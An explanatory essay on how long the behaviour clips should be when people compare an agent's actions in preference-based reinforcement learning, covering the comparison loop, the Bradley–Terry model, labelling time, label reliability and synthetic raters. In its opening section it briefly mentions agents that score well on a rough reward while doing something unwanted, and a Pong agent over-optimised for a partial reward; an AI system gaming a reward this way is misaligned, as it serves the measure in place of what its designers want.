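# How long the clips should be when people compare an agent's behaviour in preference-based reinforcement learning

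## Learning a reward from comparisons of short clips

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, where time advances in discrete steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on a screen or the angles of the robot's joints, and sends back an action. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in recent work it is usually a neural network. An episode is one complete run of the agent, from its start to its end or time limit, which many papers call a "full trajectory".

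During training, the reward function measures how well the agent is doing. It gives each step a number, called the step reward, and the sum of the step rewards over an episode is the episode return. A reinforcement learning algorithm gradually adjusts the policy to increase the episode return.

In a game, the score can often serve as the reward function. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The function would have to measure the robot's progress from its sensor readings. Designers can write a rough version, but an agent trained on it often ends up scoring well while doing something they did not want. Another option is to demonstrate the task, but this fails when a person cannot perform it. Few people could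 show a robot with many joints and a nonhuman shape how to move. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, had swarms of small robots in mind. Swarms make the problem harder because the goal concerns the whole swarm, and the designer usually does not know what any single robot should do.

People can often tell better behaviour from worse when they see it, and preference-based reinforcement learning relies on that ability. People look at two pieces of an agent's behaviour and say which is better, and a learning algorithm fits a reward function to their answers. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, such as marks out of ten, especially on robot movement tasks.

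The two pieces of behaviour that a rater compares can be whole episodes, but more often they are clips. A clip (also called a segment, fragment or partial trajectory) is a run of consecutive steps from an episode, and the clip length, L, is the number of steps in it. Someone has to choose L before the comparisons begin.

### The comparison loop

The procedure of Christiano and colleagues has become the standard example of this method. The agent starts with a random policy, and the system stores its behaviour as it acts. The system then cuts pairs of clips from the stored behaviour and shows each pair to a rater as two short videos. The rater gives the pair a label, which says that the first clip is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or they are impossible to compare.

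The raters were mostly contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm, who worked from a one- or two-sentence description of each task. An appendix to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reproduces their instructions. Raters had to pick the clip "in which better things happen", and to judge only events they could see in it. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the better clip was the one in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, with the height of the centre as a tie-breaker. For the Atari video games, raters first had to play the game for five minutes.

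The system then uses the labels to train a second neural network, the reward network. This network takes what the agent observed and did at a single step (in the Atari games, the last four observations) and outputs a number, which serves as the reward for that step. Training adjusts the network so that its outputs agree with the labels as closely as possible. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on these rewards, just as it would with a hand-written reward function. The improved policy produces new behaviour, from which the system cuts new clips.

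All of this runs at the same time. The raters keep labelling throughout training, at a rate roughly inversely proportional to the number of training steps so far. Christiano and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of collecting all the labels at the start, using a synthetic rater, which is a program that labels clips from a known reward function in place of a person. In the game of Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long volleys. The early clips came from a poor player, so the reward network had learned only part of what matters in the game, and training then optimised the policy too heavily for that part.

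With people as raters, training needed labels on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human labels for each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. On the robot tasks, the agents came close to what the same algorithm achieved with the true reward. Human labels on these tasks were between 50% and 100% as useful as synthetic ones, except on a four-legged robot, the Ant, where human labels worked better, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer a robot that stood upright. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. These comparisons are rough because each human result comes from a single training run, while the synthetic results are averages of five runs (three for Atari). The researchers also trained a simulated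 robot, Hopper, on a task with no reward function to compare against. It learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 labels, which the researchers provided themselves in under an hour.

### The formula that links labels to rewards

A label applies to a whole clip, whereas the reward network produces a number for each step. Something has to connect the two. Christiano and colleagues add up the step rewards within a clip to get its partial return, and then assume that the rater's choice depends on the difference between the two partial returns. Write $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the partial returns of clips A and B. The probability that the rater prefers A is

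$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons. The expression on the right is the logistic function of the difference. Chess rating systems use the same principle to estimate one player's chance of beating another from the gap between their ratings.

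Suppose the reward network gives clip A a partial return of 3 and clip B a partial return of 2. The difference is 1, and the logistic function of 1 is about 0.73, so the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is about 73%. A difference of 2 would make it 88%, and a difference of 0 would make it 50%. Because the probability depends only on the difference, partial returns of 103 and 102 would also give 73%.

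To fit the network one needs a measure of how badly its predictions match the labels. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the rater chose A, then $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0; if the rater chose B, the values are the other way round. For a tie both are one half. Comparisons that the rater found impossible do not enter the sum at all.

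In the example, a label for A gives a loss of −log 0.73, or 0.31. A label for B gives a larger loss of −log 0.27, or 1.31, because the network had given B the lower probability. The fitting procedure corrects the two partial returns in proportion to the probability that the network had given to the wrong answer. A label for A therefore pushes them apart in proportion to 0.27, while a label for B pushes them towards each other in proportion to 0.73. A tie also brings them closer, but with a smaller correction. Over thousands of labels, these corrections produce step rewards whose sums agree with most of the raters' choices.

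Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to allow for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Without this change, the model predicts that a rater faced with a difference of 10 will make a mistake about once in 22,000 comparisons. People make mistakes more often than that, because they sometimes press the wrong key, and they do so at about the same rate whether the choice is easy or hard. The change lowers the prediction in the example only from 0.73 to 0.71, but it also prevents any prediction from exceeding 0.95. A mistake on a pair with a difference of 10 then produces a loss of about 3 instead of 10, so it distorts the rewards less.

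The formula gives a good event the same weight whether it happens in the first step of the clip or the last, and it ignores everything outside the clip. This simplifies the arithmetic, but it may well be wrong as a description of how people judge a video.

### From whole episodes to clips

The first researchers to train agents this way used complete demonstrations instead of clips. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues had an expert rank each new demonstration by a robot against earlier ones. In one task, a robot had to find its way through a maze, and each demonstration lasted 2,000 steps.

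The runs were so long because the method summarised each demonstration as a histogram, which means little unless the run is long enough to fill it. The method sorted the readings of the robot's sensors and motors into at most a thousand typical situations, recorded the fraction of time the robot spent in each, and then learned a weight for every situation. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) kept the same summary and focused on choosing demonstrations well, so that the expert would have fewer to rank. About fifteen were enough on each of two small test problems.

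However, the expert in these experiments was a program rather than a person. In the maze, it preferred whichever run reached the goal earlier or came closer to it, and declared a tie when the gap was under 50 steps or 50 units of distance. *APRIL* used similar rules. The method was meant for human experts, but these experiments did not test whether a person can watch two runs of 2,000 steps and rank them reliably.

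Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, argued for short clips. They thought a pair of short demonstrations was easier for an expert to assess, and their method did not need to fill a histogram. Both clips in a pair began from the same state, which the algorithm selected, and in two of their four tasks the clips ran for only ten steps. With a shared start, if one clip goes better than the other, the difference is due to the policy or to luck, not to an easier starting position.

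The drawback is that someone must be able to put the agent into any state at will, which is seldom possible outside a simulator. Someone must also know which states are worth starting from. In a bicycle-balancing task, Wilson and colleagues used only starts in which the bicycle was nearly upright, because from most other positions it goes into a spiral that no policy can correct, and all policies then look alike. These experiments also used a program instead of human raters. The program was given a good policy in advance. It compared each clip with what that policy would have done from the same start and chose the closer match, with some random error.

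Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, described the choice between short and long demonstrations as a trade-off. Short ones require knowledge of the interesting starting states and a user who can judge part of a behaviour in isolation. Long ones require neither, but they take patience to watch and raise the chance of a mistaken ranking. The 2014 experiments stayed with long demonstrations, of 3,000 steps for balancing a pole on a cart and up to 30,000 for the bicycle task. Programs again supplied the preferences in the simulated tasks where the paper describes how the ranking was done. Yet the same researchers had doubts from the beginning about using whole episodes. They remarked in 2011 that an expert might like or dislike only a fragment of a run, and in 2014 they imagined a robot that could ask its user whether the trouble lay in its dancing or its running.

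Christiano and colleagues adopted Wilson's short clips but dropped the requirement that both clips in a pair start in the same state. They took clips from wherever the agent was during training, so the starting states almost never match. One clip may show a robot in full stride and the other a robot on its back. They conceded that this makes comparisons harder to interpret, but took the success of the training as evidence that the difficulty was tolerable. Their method needs no resets and no list of interesting states, which is a large part of why it could be used in complicated environments. They also estimated that comparing whole episodes would have taken about ten times as much human time per label. Of these clip experiments, only theirs used human labellers.

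### Steps and seconds

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) used clips that lasted between one and two seconds. In the robot tasks, every clip lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. In the Atari games, each clip lasted 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds.

A step count alone gives little idea of how long a clip lasts, since the same stretch of video can contain anywhere from 15 to 60 steps. A step is whatever interval the environment's designer chose between one action and the next. Some simulated robots act ten times a second and others forty. In the Atari games, the game repeats each action for four frames, so the agent takes fifteen steps a second although the game runs at sixty frames a second. The range is much wider when the older experiments are included, as the table shows. The table's last column is calculated by division. For the bicycle, Wilson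 and colleagues describe 300 steps as "a few seconds", which I have taken to mean about three.

| What the rater compared | Steps | Time covered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment, whole episode (Akrour and colleagues, 2012) | 12 | 12 months | 1 a month |
| Bicycle, whole episode (Akrour and colleagues, 2014) | up to 30,000 | some minutes | about 100 a second |
| Bicycle, clip (Wilson and colleagues) | 300 | a few seconds | about 100 a second |
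| Simulated robots, clip (Christiano and colleagues) | 15 to 60 | 1.5 seconds | 10 to 40 a second |
| Atari games, clip (Christiano and colleagues) | 25 | 1.7 seconds | 15 a second |

The number of steps in a clip doesn't show how much of an episode it covers. The cancer clip has the fewest steps here, at twelve, but it covers a complete course of simulated treatment. The 300 steps of bicycle riding are only a small part of an episode.

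Even so, a short clip may be enough. Akrour and colleagues noticed in 2014 that their bicycle controllers tended either to fall within 300 steps or to stay up until the end. If that holds for other controllers too, a clip of the first 300 steps would show a rater most of what they could learn from the remaining 29,700. A designer can use the step rate to convert a clip's length into seconds, but how much a rater can learn from those seconds depends on how quickly good and bad behaviour start to look different in that task.

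Copying a clip length in steps from one environment to another is risky because the duration of a step varies. The 25 steps that make 1.7 seconds of an Atari game would make 2.5 seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, and about 0.6 seconds for one that acts forty times a second. Keeping the clip at 1.7 seconds would take 17 steps for the slower robot and 68 for the faster one. Playing the video faster or slower than the environment runs also changes how long the rater watches. A useful report of clip length therefore gives the number of steps, the steps per second and the playback speed.

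## How long a comparison takes and how much it teaches

A rater has to watch both clips before answering, so clip length affects how long each label takes. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare a pair of one-to-two-second clips. Each experiment with human raters took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. The 30-minute figure fits the robot tasks, where 700 labels at 3 to 5 seconds each take 35 to 58 minutes. The 5-hour figure fits the Atari games only if raters averaged 3.3 seconds for each of the 5,500 labels, which is near the fast end of the 3-to-5-second range.

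Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about 5 hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. If each clip had taken ten times as long to judge, human time would have been by far the largest expense.

These figures exclude the time raters spend learning the job. Atari raters had to play for five minutes first, which adds 0.3 seconds per label for someone who gives 1,000 labels. For someone who gives only 50, it adds 6 seconds per label, which is longer than the comparison itself takes.

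### What a longer clip adds

When Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare longer clips, each clip helped the training significantly more, but each frame of video helped significantly less. To see how both can be true, suppose an agent scores at random, on average once in 100 steps, and nothing else in the game matters. About 2% of pairs of one-step clips then contain a score, and the rest are ties. With 25-step clips, about 40% of pairs contain a score, so the rater watches 25 times as much video and sees something worth judging 20 times as often. With 100-step clips, the share rises to 87%, so the rater watches four times as much video as with 25-step clips but gets only about twice as many useful pairs.

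In the Atari experiments, the synthetic rater often had to declare a tie because the agent scored no points in either clip. According to Christiano and colleagues, such ties never made up a large majority of the labels, because the system compared clips rather than single states.

To find out how much clips contribute to their method, Christiano and colleagues replaced them with single steps and trained agents on the robot tasks with 700 synthetic labels, averaging five runs. They left out the Atari games because the reward network there needs several consecutive frames. Comparing the training curves, they found "large performance differences" in favour of full clips. They add that single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to reach the same results, but don't estimate how many.

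A synthetic rater answers instantly at any length, so this ablation measures how much a label helps training but not how long a person would take to give it. Both versions received 700 labels, but the one-step labels covered 1,400 steps of behaviour and the ordinary ones between 21,000 and 84,000. The result therefore supports the claim that longer clips help more per clip. It can't test the claim about frames, which the paper supports only with the researchers' experience with human raters. The ablation also compares only two lengths, so a half-second clip might have done nearly as well as a 1.5-second one.

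### Two accounts of very short clips

The two versions of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* give different reasons for using clips of one to two seconds. In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues wrote that raters shown short clips needed a while just to understand the situation. With longer clips, the time to judge a pair grew roughly linearly with clip length. They tried to choose the shortest clip length for which this linear relationship held.

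The conference version leaves out the linear growth. It reports that in Christiano and colleagues' early experiments, shortening clips below one to two seconds did not significantly reduce the time per label, so shorter clips seemed a worse use of a rater's time.

The two accounts are compatible. Together they describe a comparison time that is nearly constant for very short clips, then rises linearly with clip length once clips are longer than about one or two seconds. Below that length, shortening a clip loses information and saves almost no time. However, neither account gives the comparison times, the clip lengths tried or the number of raters, and a small early test could easily miss a modest saving in time.

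The preprint is more useful for designing comparisons on a new task, because it describes a procedure for finding the clip length at which labelling time starts to climb. The one to two seconds in the conference version may hold only for those videos and raters. If a crowded scene takes four seconds to make sense of, labelling time would probably start to climb at a longer clip length.

### A formula for labelling time

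Above the bend, a straight line describes the time per label:

$$t = a + b\,d$$

Here $t$ is the time per label and $d$ is the duration of one clip, both in seconds. The fixed time $a$ covers everything that does not depend on duration, such as getting oriented, deciding, pressing a key and waiting for the next pair. The rate $b$ is the number of seconds spent watching for each second of clip. It is 1 if both clips play once, side by side, at normal speed, and 2 if they play one after the other. Replays raise it. An hour of work produces $3600/(a + b\,d)$ labels.

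The table assumes a fixed time of 2 seconds and a rate of 1, both invented. The last column counts only the video on one side of the screen.

| Clip duration | Time per label | Labels per hour | Video watched per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 1,440 | 12 minutes |
| 1.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds | about 1,030 | 26 minutes |
| 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 720 | 36 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 12 seconds | 300 | 50 minutes |
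| 60 seconds (a whole episode) | 62 seconds | about 58 | 58 minutes |

Doubling the clip from 1.5 to 3 seconds raises the time per label by 43%, so the longer clip is worth using only if its label provides at least 43% more information. A label on the 60-second episode would have to provide about 18 times as much information as one on a 1.5-second clip.

The first row is probably too optimistic. The formula predicts that cutting a clip from 1.5 to 0.5 seconds saves a full second per label, but Christiano and colleagues found no significant time saving from shortening clips that were already short. The linear formula should not be used for clips shorter than the shortest one that someone has timed.

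A single average time is not enough to find $a$ and $b$. If labels take 3.5 seconds on 1.5-second clips, the fixed time could be 2 seconds with a rate of 1, or 0.5 seconds with a rate of 2. With the second pair of values, the 60-second episode takes about two minutes to judge, and an hour yields 30 labels instead of 58. To find both values, a designer has to time raters on at least two clip lengths.

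Some analyses leave out the time that each comparison takes regardless of clip length. In *SP3O* (2026), a method that trains a policy from clip preferences without fitting a reward function first, the budget is the number of steps the rater views. With a budget of N steps and two clips of L steps in each pair, the rater can make N/(2L) comparisons, so halving the clips doubles the number of labels. In the invented example, however, halving a 1.5-second clip raises the number of labels per hour by only 27%, from about 1,030 to about 1,310. Counting only steps therefore underestimates the time a person needs to compare very short clips.

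### Why a label carries at most one bit

A longer clip gives the rater more to look at, but the learning algorithm still receives only "A" or "B". Information theory measures how much such an answer can convey. If the system expects the answer A with probability $p$, the answer carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is largest when both answers are equally likely, and then it equals exactly one bit. At $p = 0.73$ it is 0.84 bits, and at $p = 0.95$ only 0.29, since the system could already guess the answer. Clip length does not appear in the formula. Allowing ties adds a third answer and lifts the maximum to 1.58 bits, again whatever the length.

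Human error reduces the maximum information a label can carry. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, they choose the wrong clip in 5% of clear cases, and a two-way label carries at most 0.71 bits.

A label can carry at most one bit of information, and labels on very short clips usually carry far less about the reward. Two single steps of a walking robot may look almost the same, so the rater's choice between them is close to random. The system can't predict a random choice, but it learns nothing about the reward from one either. In a longer clip, the differences have time to add up, and the rater's answer depends more on how the robot behaved, which can bring the label closer to one bit.

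This puts whole episodes at a large disadvantage in the invented example. An hour of judging 60-second episodes yields at most 58 bits, even with perfect answers. The 1,030 labels on short clips yield as much if each carries 0.056 bits, which a rater achieves by picking the better clip about 64% of the time.

The comparison makes short clips look better than they are, though, because it holds only if every bit of information is new and useful. A thousand labels on nearly identical pairs give mostly the same information. If the task is to park a car, clips that never show the car stopping cannot teach the system where to stop, however many the rater labels.

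### Labelling times in later studies

The clearest measurements of the fixed time and the time per item in a judgement come from a task without video. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed crowd workers who judged whether words had positive or negative associations. In one version, 83 people picked the most positive word from a list and then labelled it positive or negative. Their answers took about 4.01 seconds plus 0.63 seconds for each word on the list. By that formula, a four-word list takes about 6.5 seconds, more than half of which is fixed. A straight line fitted the times significantly better than a logarithmic curve.

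Ranking the whole list instead took 4.4 seconds per word, with almost no fixed time. The time therefore depends heavily on what the rater has to do with the material. Choosing the better of two clips is more like picking a word than ranking a list, but we can infer little about the constants for video from those for words.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues then simulated the learning, using existing human ratings to model the annotators. To classify 75% of words correctly, the system needed about 1,310 plain labels, 468 choices from lists of four, or 191 rankings of four. Multiplying these counts by the measured time per answer gives roughly 95, 51 and 55 minutes. Rankings therefore took slightly longer overall than choices, despite requiring fewer than half as many answers. Choosing from ten words also taught the system more per answer than choosing from three, but less per second.

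Longer clips involve the same trade-off as longer lists, but without one of the benefits. Adding a word to a list raises the maximum information in the response because it adds a possible answer, whereas a longer clip takes more time to watch and leaves the rater with the same two answers.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared two interfaces for judging robot videos. One showed pairs of clips, and the other let people sort clips into two groups and judge the groups against each other. Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes on each, teaching the Hopper robot to move, and gave 86.7% more labels with the group interface. In three separate demonstrations, the researchers gave 601 labels in about 35 minutes, 616 in 40 and 1,032 in 34, which works out at 3.5, 3.9 and 2.0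 seconds per label.

Those last figures are similar to the 3 to 5 seconds of 2017 but not directly comparable, because a single verdict on two groups generates as many labels as there are clips in the larger group, and the time includes browsing for clips to compare. Each verdict still has only two possible outcomes. Sorting the clips adds some information, but the resulting labels are not independent judgements. This fits a simulation by Kompatscher and colleagues, in which agents trained on automatically selected groups did worse than agents trained on the same number of labels from ordinary pairs.

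Participants also reported on mental effort, which timing does not measure. One found ordinary pairs quicker to judge and less mentally demanding than groups, even though the group interface allowed more comparisons at once.

Other recent experiments with human labels used clips close to the 2017 length. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) and *CLARIFY* (2025) used clips of 1.5 seconds, or 50 steps. *STAIR* (2025) used clips of about one second (20 steps) in one experiment and about two seconds (50 steps) in another. All three papers report clip lengths and label counts but not labelling times. Time was hardly a constraint for them. The largest human-labelled set in *CLARIFY* had 100 labels per run, which would take five to eight minutes at 3 to 5 seconds each. The raters in all three were the researchers, who knew the tasks well, so their times would probably have underestimated the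 fixed time per comparison for a contractor seeing the robot for the first time.

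## How clip length affects the reliability of labels

A longer clip takes longer to judge, so its label should also be more reliable. A label can be reliable in three senses. It is repeatable if the rater would give the same answer on seeing the pair again. It is accurate if the preferred clip has the higher partial return under the true reward function. It is representative if the preferred clip came from the better policy.

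A label can be repeatable without being accurate. For example, someone who always prefers the robot with the longer stride, whatever its speed, gives repeatable labels that are often inaccurate. Even a perfectly accurate rater will sometimes prefer a clip from the worse policy, because a good policy can perform badly at times.

### How often the better policy produces the better clip

Suppose policy A earns 0.1 more reward per step than policy B on average, and each policy's step rewards vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the variation at one step is independent of the variation at the next. Over L steps, the expected gap between the two partial returns is 0.1L. The random variations partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the gap is only √(2L). If the variations follow a normal distribution, A's clip has the higher partial return with probability

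$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1\,L}{\sqrt{2L}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1\sqrt{L}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The middle column of the table gives the results.

| Clip length (steps) | Independent steps | Correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 400 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
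| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

Even a rater who adds up the rewards without error prefers the worse policy's clip 47% of the time when clips last one step and 24% of the time when they last 100 steps. Clips must last about 330 steps for this rater to prefer the better policy's clip 90% of the time.

Real step rewards are seldom independent. A robot that stumbles stays off balance for a while, so one bad step is usually followed by more. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.9 between the rewards of neighbouring steps, 0.81 between those two steps apart, and so on. A 100-step clip then provides as much information about the policy as about six independent steps would.

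Correlation can also make labels more reliable. A walking robot, for example, speeds up and slows down within each stride, so two half-stride clips may show one robot at its fastest and the other at its slowest. Clips that cover whole strides average out this variation.

The worst case is a difference that lasts for the whole clip, such as one robot starting on its back. Suppose each clip's starting position shifts all its step rewards by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The total shift grows with clip length as fast as the policy's advantage does, so the probability never exceeds 0.64, however long the clip. Starting both clips from the same state, as Wilson and colleagues did, removes this problem.

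Labels that represent a policy's overall behaviour matter most when choosing between two policies. Accuracy matters more when fitting a reward function. If a rater correctly prefers a good moment from a bad policy, the label still helps train the reward network to recognise good behaviour.

### Why nearly equal clips give noisy labels

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater picks the wrong clip 5% of the time when the partial returns differ by 3, 27% of the time when they differ by 1, and 45% of the time when they differ by 0.2. Accuracy therefore depends on how many pairs have nearly equal returns.

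Longer clips usually leave fewer pairs with nearly equal partial returns. In the example with independent steps, two clips from the same policy have partial returns within 1 of each other in 52% of pairs when the clips are one step long, 11% at 25 steps and 6% at 100. This makes labels more reliable only if a rater can notice a difference of 1 as easily in a long clip as in a short one.

Mu and colleagues tested whether people label pairs of clips less reliably when the clips' true returns are close. They grouped the pairs into levels by the difference in return and collected labels on 60 pairs at each level. The share of labels that matched the true returns fell as the difference shrank. The paper reports these shares only in a graph. With 60 labels, a match rate of 80% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring levels could be due to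 chance.

Every clip lasted 1.5 seconds, or 50 steps, so this experiment can't show whether longer clips would have reduced the errors. The instructions may also explain some of the mismatches. For the two-legged Walker, raters first had to check which robot was upright, and compare speeds only if that didn't settle the choice. The true reward function scores each step with a single number, and the total can favour a different clip than the one these instructions favour. *CLARIFY* describes a similar test at the same clip length, with 20 pairs at each level of difference.

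Many systems make the problem worse in how they choose pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks and asked raters about the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. Mu and colleagues showed, under simplified assumptions, that this rule favours pairs with similar returns, which are the hardest for a person to judge. Their own method also looks for clips that show visibly different behaviours. In a second human test, with 20 labels per run and three runs per method, raters found its pairs easier to tell apart. Very unequal pairs have a drawback too, because the system can often predict the rater's answer without asking.

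For their main experiments, Mu and colleagues used a synthetic rater that compares the returns of the two episodes the clips came from. It answers at random if the returns differ by less than a set fraction of the agent's recent average return. With that fraction at 30%, the rater could distinguish only 24% to 36% of the pairs that the disagreement rule selected on four movement tasks, and it guessed on the rest. If half of those guesses were wrong, about a third of all its labels were wrong.

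This rater uses whole episodes to decide when to guess, so it would guess just as often on the same episodes whether the clips had 5 steps or 500. Experiments with it therefore can't show how clip length affects the difficulty of a close comparison.

### When raters agree with each other

The largest set of human labels comes from *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024). Crowd workers compared clips of the simulated Walker learning to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair, and 2,033 took part overall.

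Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they all agree. Kappa was about 0.1 in the first round of labelling, when the robot moved almost at random, and 0.45 in the last. Both rounds used the same labelling method, so the change reflects the behaviour in the clips. A designer who tests one clip length early in training and another late could mistake this change for an effect of clip length.

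Raters could agree with each other and still be wrong. In the first round, the majority's answer matched the true returns on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The synthetic rater never labelled a pair as a tie, so any pair the crowd called equal counted as a mismatch, even if the returns were very close.

Policies trained on human labels nevertheless did better at this stage than those trained on synthetic labels. After the last round, when raters agreed most, policies trained on synthetic labels did better. On the standing task, for example, they reached 96% of the return of a policy trained on the true reward, compared with 61% for policies trained on human labels. As the robot came closer to the target behaviour, people seemed less able to tell how it should improve.

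Removing disputed pairs did not help much either. Metcalf and colleagues compared policies trained on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement against policies trained on 100 random pairs. The policies trained on random pairs were better at standing and walking, and about as good at running. High agreement may mean only that a pair was easy to judge, and easy pairs can leave out the distinctions that are most important for the reward network to learn.

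### Synthetic raters that make mistakes

Most experiments use synthetic raters, and a rater that never errs tells a designer little about human labels. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of synthetic raters with different faults. All of them start from the Bradley–Terry formula with two added numbers, β and γ:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (W_A - W_B)}}, \qquad W = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \gamma^{\,L-t}\, r_t$$

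Here $r_t$ is the true reward at step t, and β controls how consistently the rater picks the clip with the higher score. At β = 0 the rater picks either clip with equal probability, and as β approaches infinity the rater always picks the higher score. γ sets the weight of earlier steps. At γ = 1 every step counts equally and W is the partial return.

| Rater | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the higher partial return |
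| Stoc | Picks at random with the probabilities above, with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the opposite of the Oracle's answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no label if both partial returns fall below a threshold |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the partial returns differ by less than a threshold |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one |

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on simulated walking robots with 50-step clips and on robot arms with 25-step clips. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal raters but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc, so wrong labels reduced performance more than missing or tied ones.

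They also tried a correction based on the assumption in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that raters answer at random 10% of the time. The correction barely helped one of the algorithms on the Walker with 500 labels from the Mistake rater. One possible reason is that the Mistake rater is wrong twice as often as the correction assumes.

The experiments did not vary clip length within a task, but the formulas show how it would affect each rater's errors. Stoc makes fewer errors on longer clips if the partial returns of the two clips differ more, while Mistake's error rate is the same at any length.

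The Equal rater's threshold grows with clip length. Lee and colleagues set it to 10% of the total reward the current policy earns on average over the same number of steps. If the average step reward is 1, the threshold is 0.1 for one step, 2.5 for 25 steps and 10 for 100. If step rewards also vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, as before, two clips from the same policy tie in 6%, 28% and 52% of cases, respectively. This threshold makes longer clips look harder to tell apart, the opposite of the result with a fixed threshold of 1.

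The smallest difference that people notice between two clips may be a fixed amount or a percentage, depending on what they are judging. Someone who counts points in a game can see a one-point difference in a clip of any length, whereas someone who judges running speed may notice a difference only if it is at least several percent. A simulation that compares clip lengths should therefore try both kinds of threshold.

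Lee and colleagues gave each faulty rater only one fault, and acknowledged that these raters might not model a person exactly. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) combines all five faults in one rater. That rater is probably closer to a human, but combining the faults makes it harder to tell which one caused a poor result.

### Ties and pairs that raters cannot compare

In Mu and colleagues' experiments, raters could not label two clips as equal, so a rater who saw no difference had to guess. An "equal" button lets raters report the tie, which is more useful than a guess.

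In games where the agent rarely scores, longer clips make ties less common. In the earlier example, where the agent scores once every 100 steps on average, a synthetic rater that counts points labels 64% of pairs as ties when the clips are 25 steps long and 31% when they are 100 steps long. These figures are higher than the shares of pairs in which neither clip contains a score, because two clips with one point each also tie.

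Christiano and colleagues considered ties informative as long as they were not too common. If nearly every label is a tie, the network can fit almost all of them by giving every step the same reward, which gives the agent no basis for choosing one action over another.

People may prefer one of two clips even when both have the same score. In Enduro, a racing game, human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. The agent trained on their labels did better than one that the same researchers trained on the game's true reward. Preferences between clips with equal scores are inaccurate by the strict definition, but here they gave the agent guidance that the score did not.

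Results from *B-Pref* also support allowing ties. On a hard task with a four-legged walking robot, labels from the Equal and Skip raters were more useful than those from the Oracle, which always chose a side. Selecting the pairs that the reward networks were most uncertain about produced more ties than other selection rules, but also better policies. Metcalf and colleagues likewise suggested that ties helped explain why human labels did better than synthetic ones in their first round.

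"Cannot tell" should be a separate answer from "equal", because the system learns from ties but discards pairs that the rater cannot compare. If raters press "equal" whenever a clip confuses them, the network learns that two pieces of behaviour are equally good when the raters don't know whether they are. In Metcalf and colleagues' first round, raters voted "cannot tell" on 27 of 200 pairs. Those answers took rater time and produced no labels, so a comparison of clip lengths should count them.

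The wording of the options matters as well. *STAIR* offered "indistinguishable" as its third answer, which could mean that the two clips were equally good or that the rater could not decide, for instance because the clips showed different stages of the task. The Skip rater in *B-Pref* instead refuses to compare two bad clips, even when one is clearly better than the other.

### What can go wrong as clips get longer

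In the first example, a longer clip always makes the label more representative because the rater takes in every step. In practice, people sometimes look away, and they have more opportunities to miss something in a minute than in a second. The 10% correction of Christiano and colleagues doesn't account for this, because it treats the chance of a random answer as fixed.

Suppose a rater has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of losing track and ending up guessing, a rate invented for illustration. If steps are independent, the chance that the label favours the better policy is 0.63 for 25-step clips and 0.74 for 100-step clips. It peaks at about 0.79 near 300 steps and falls to 0.68 at 1,000. A lower lapse rate moves the peak towards longer clips. To find the peak for real raters, a designer would need to know how often they lose track.

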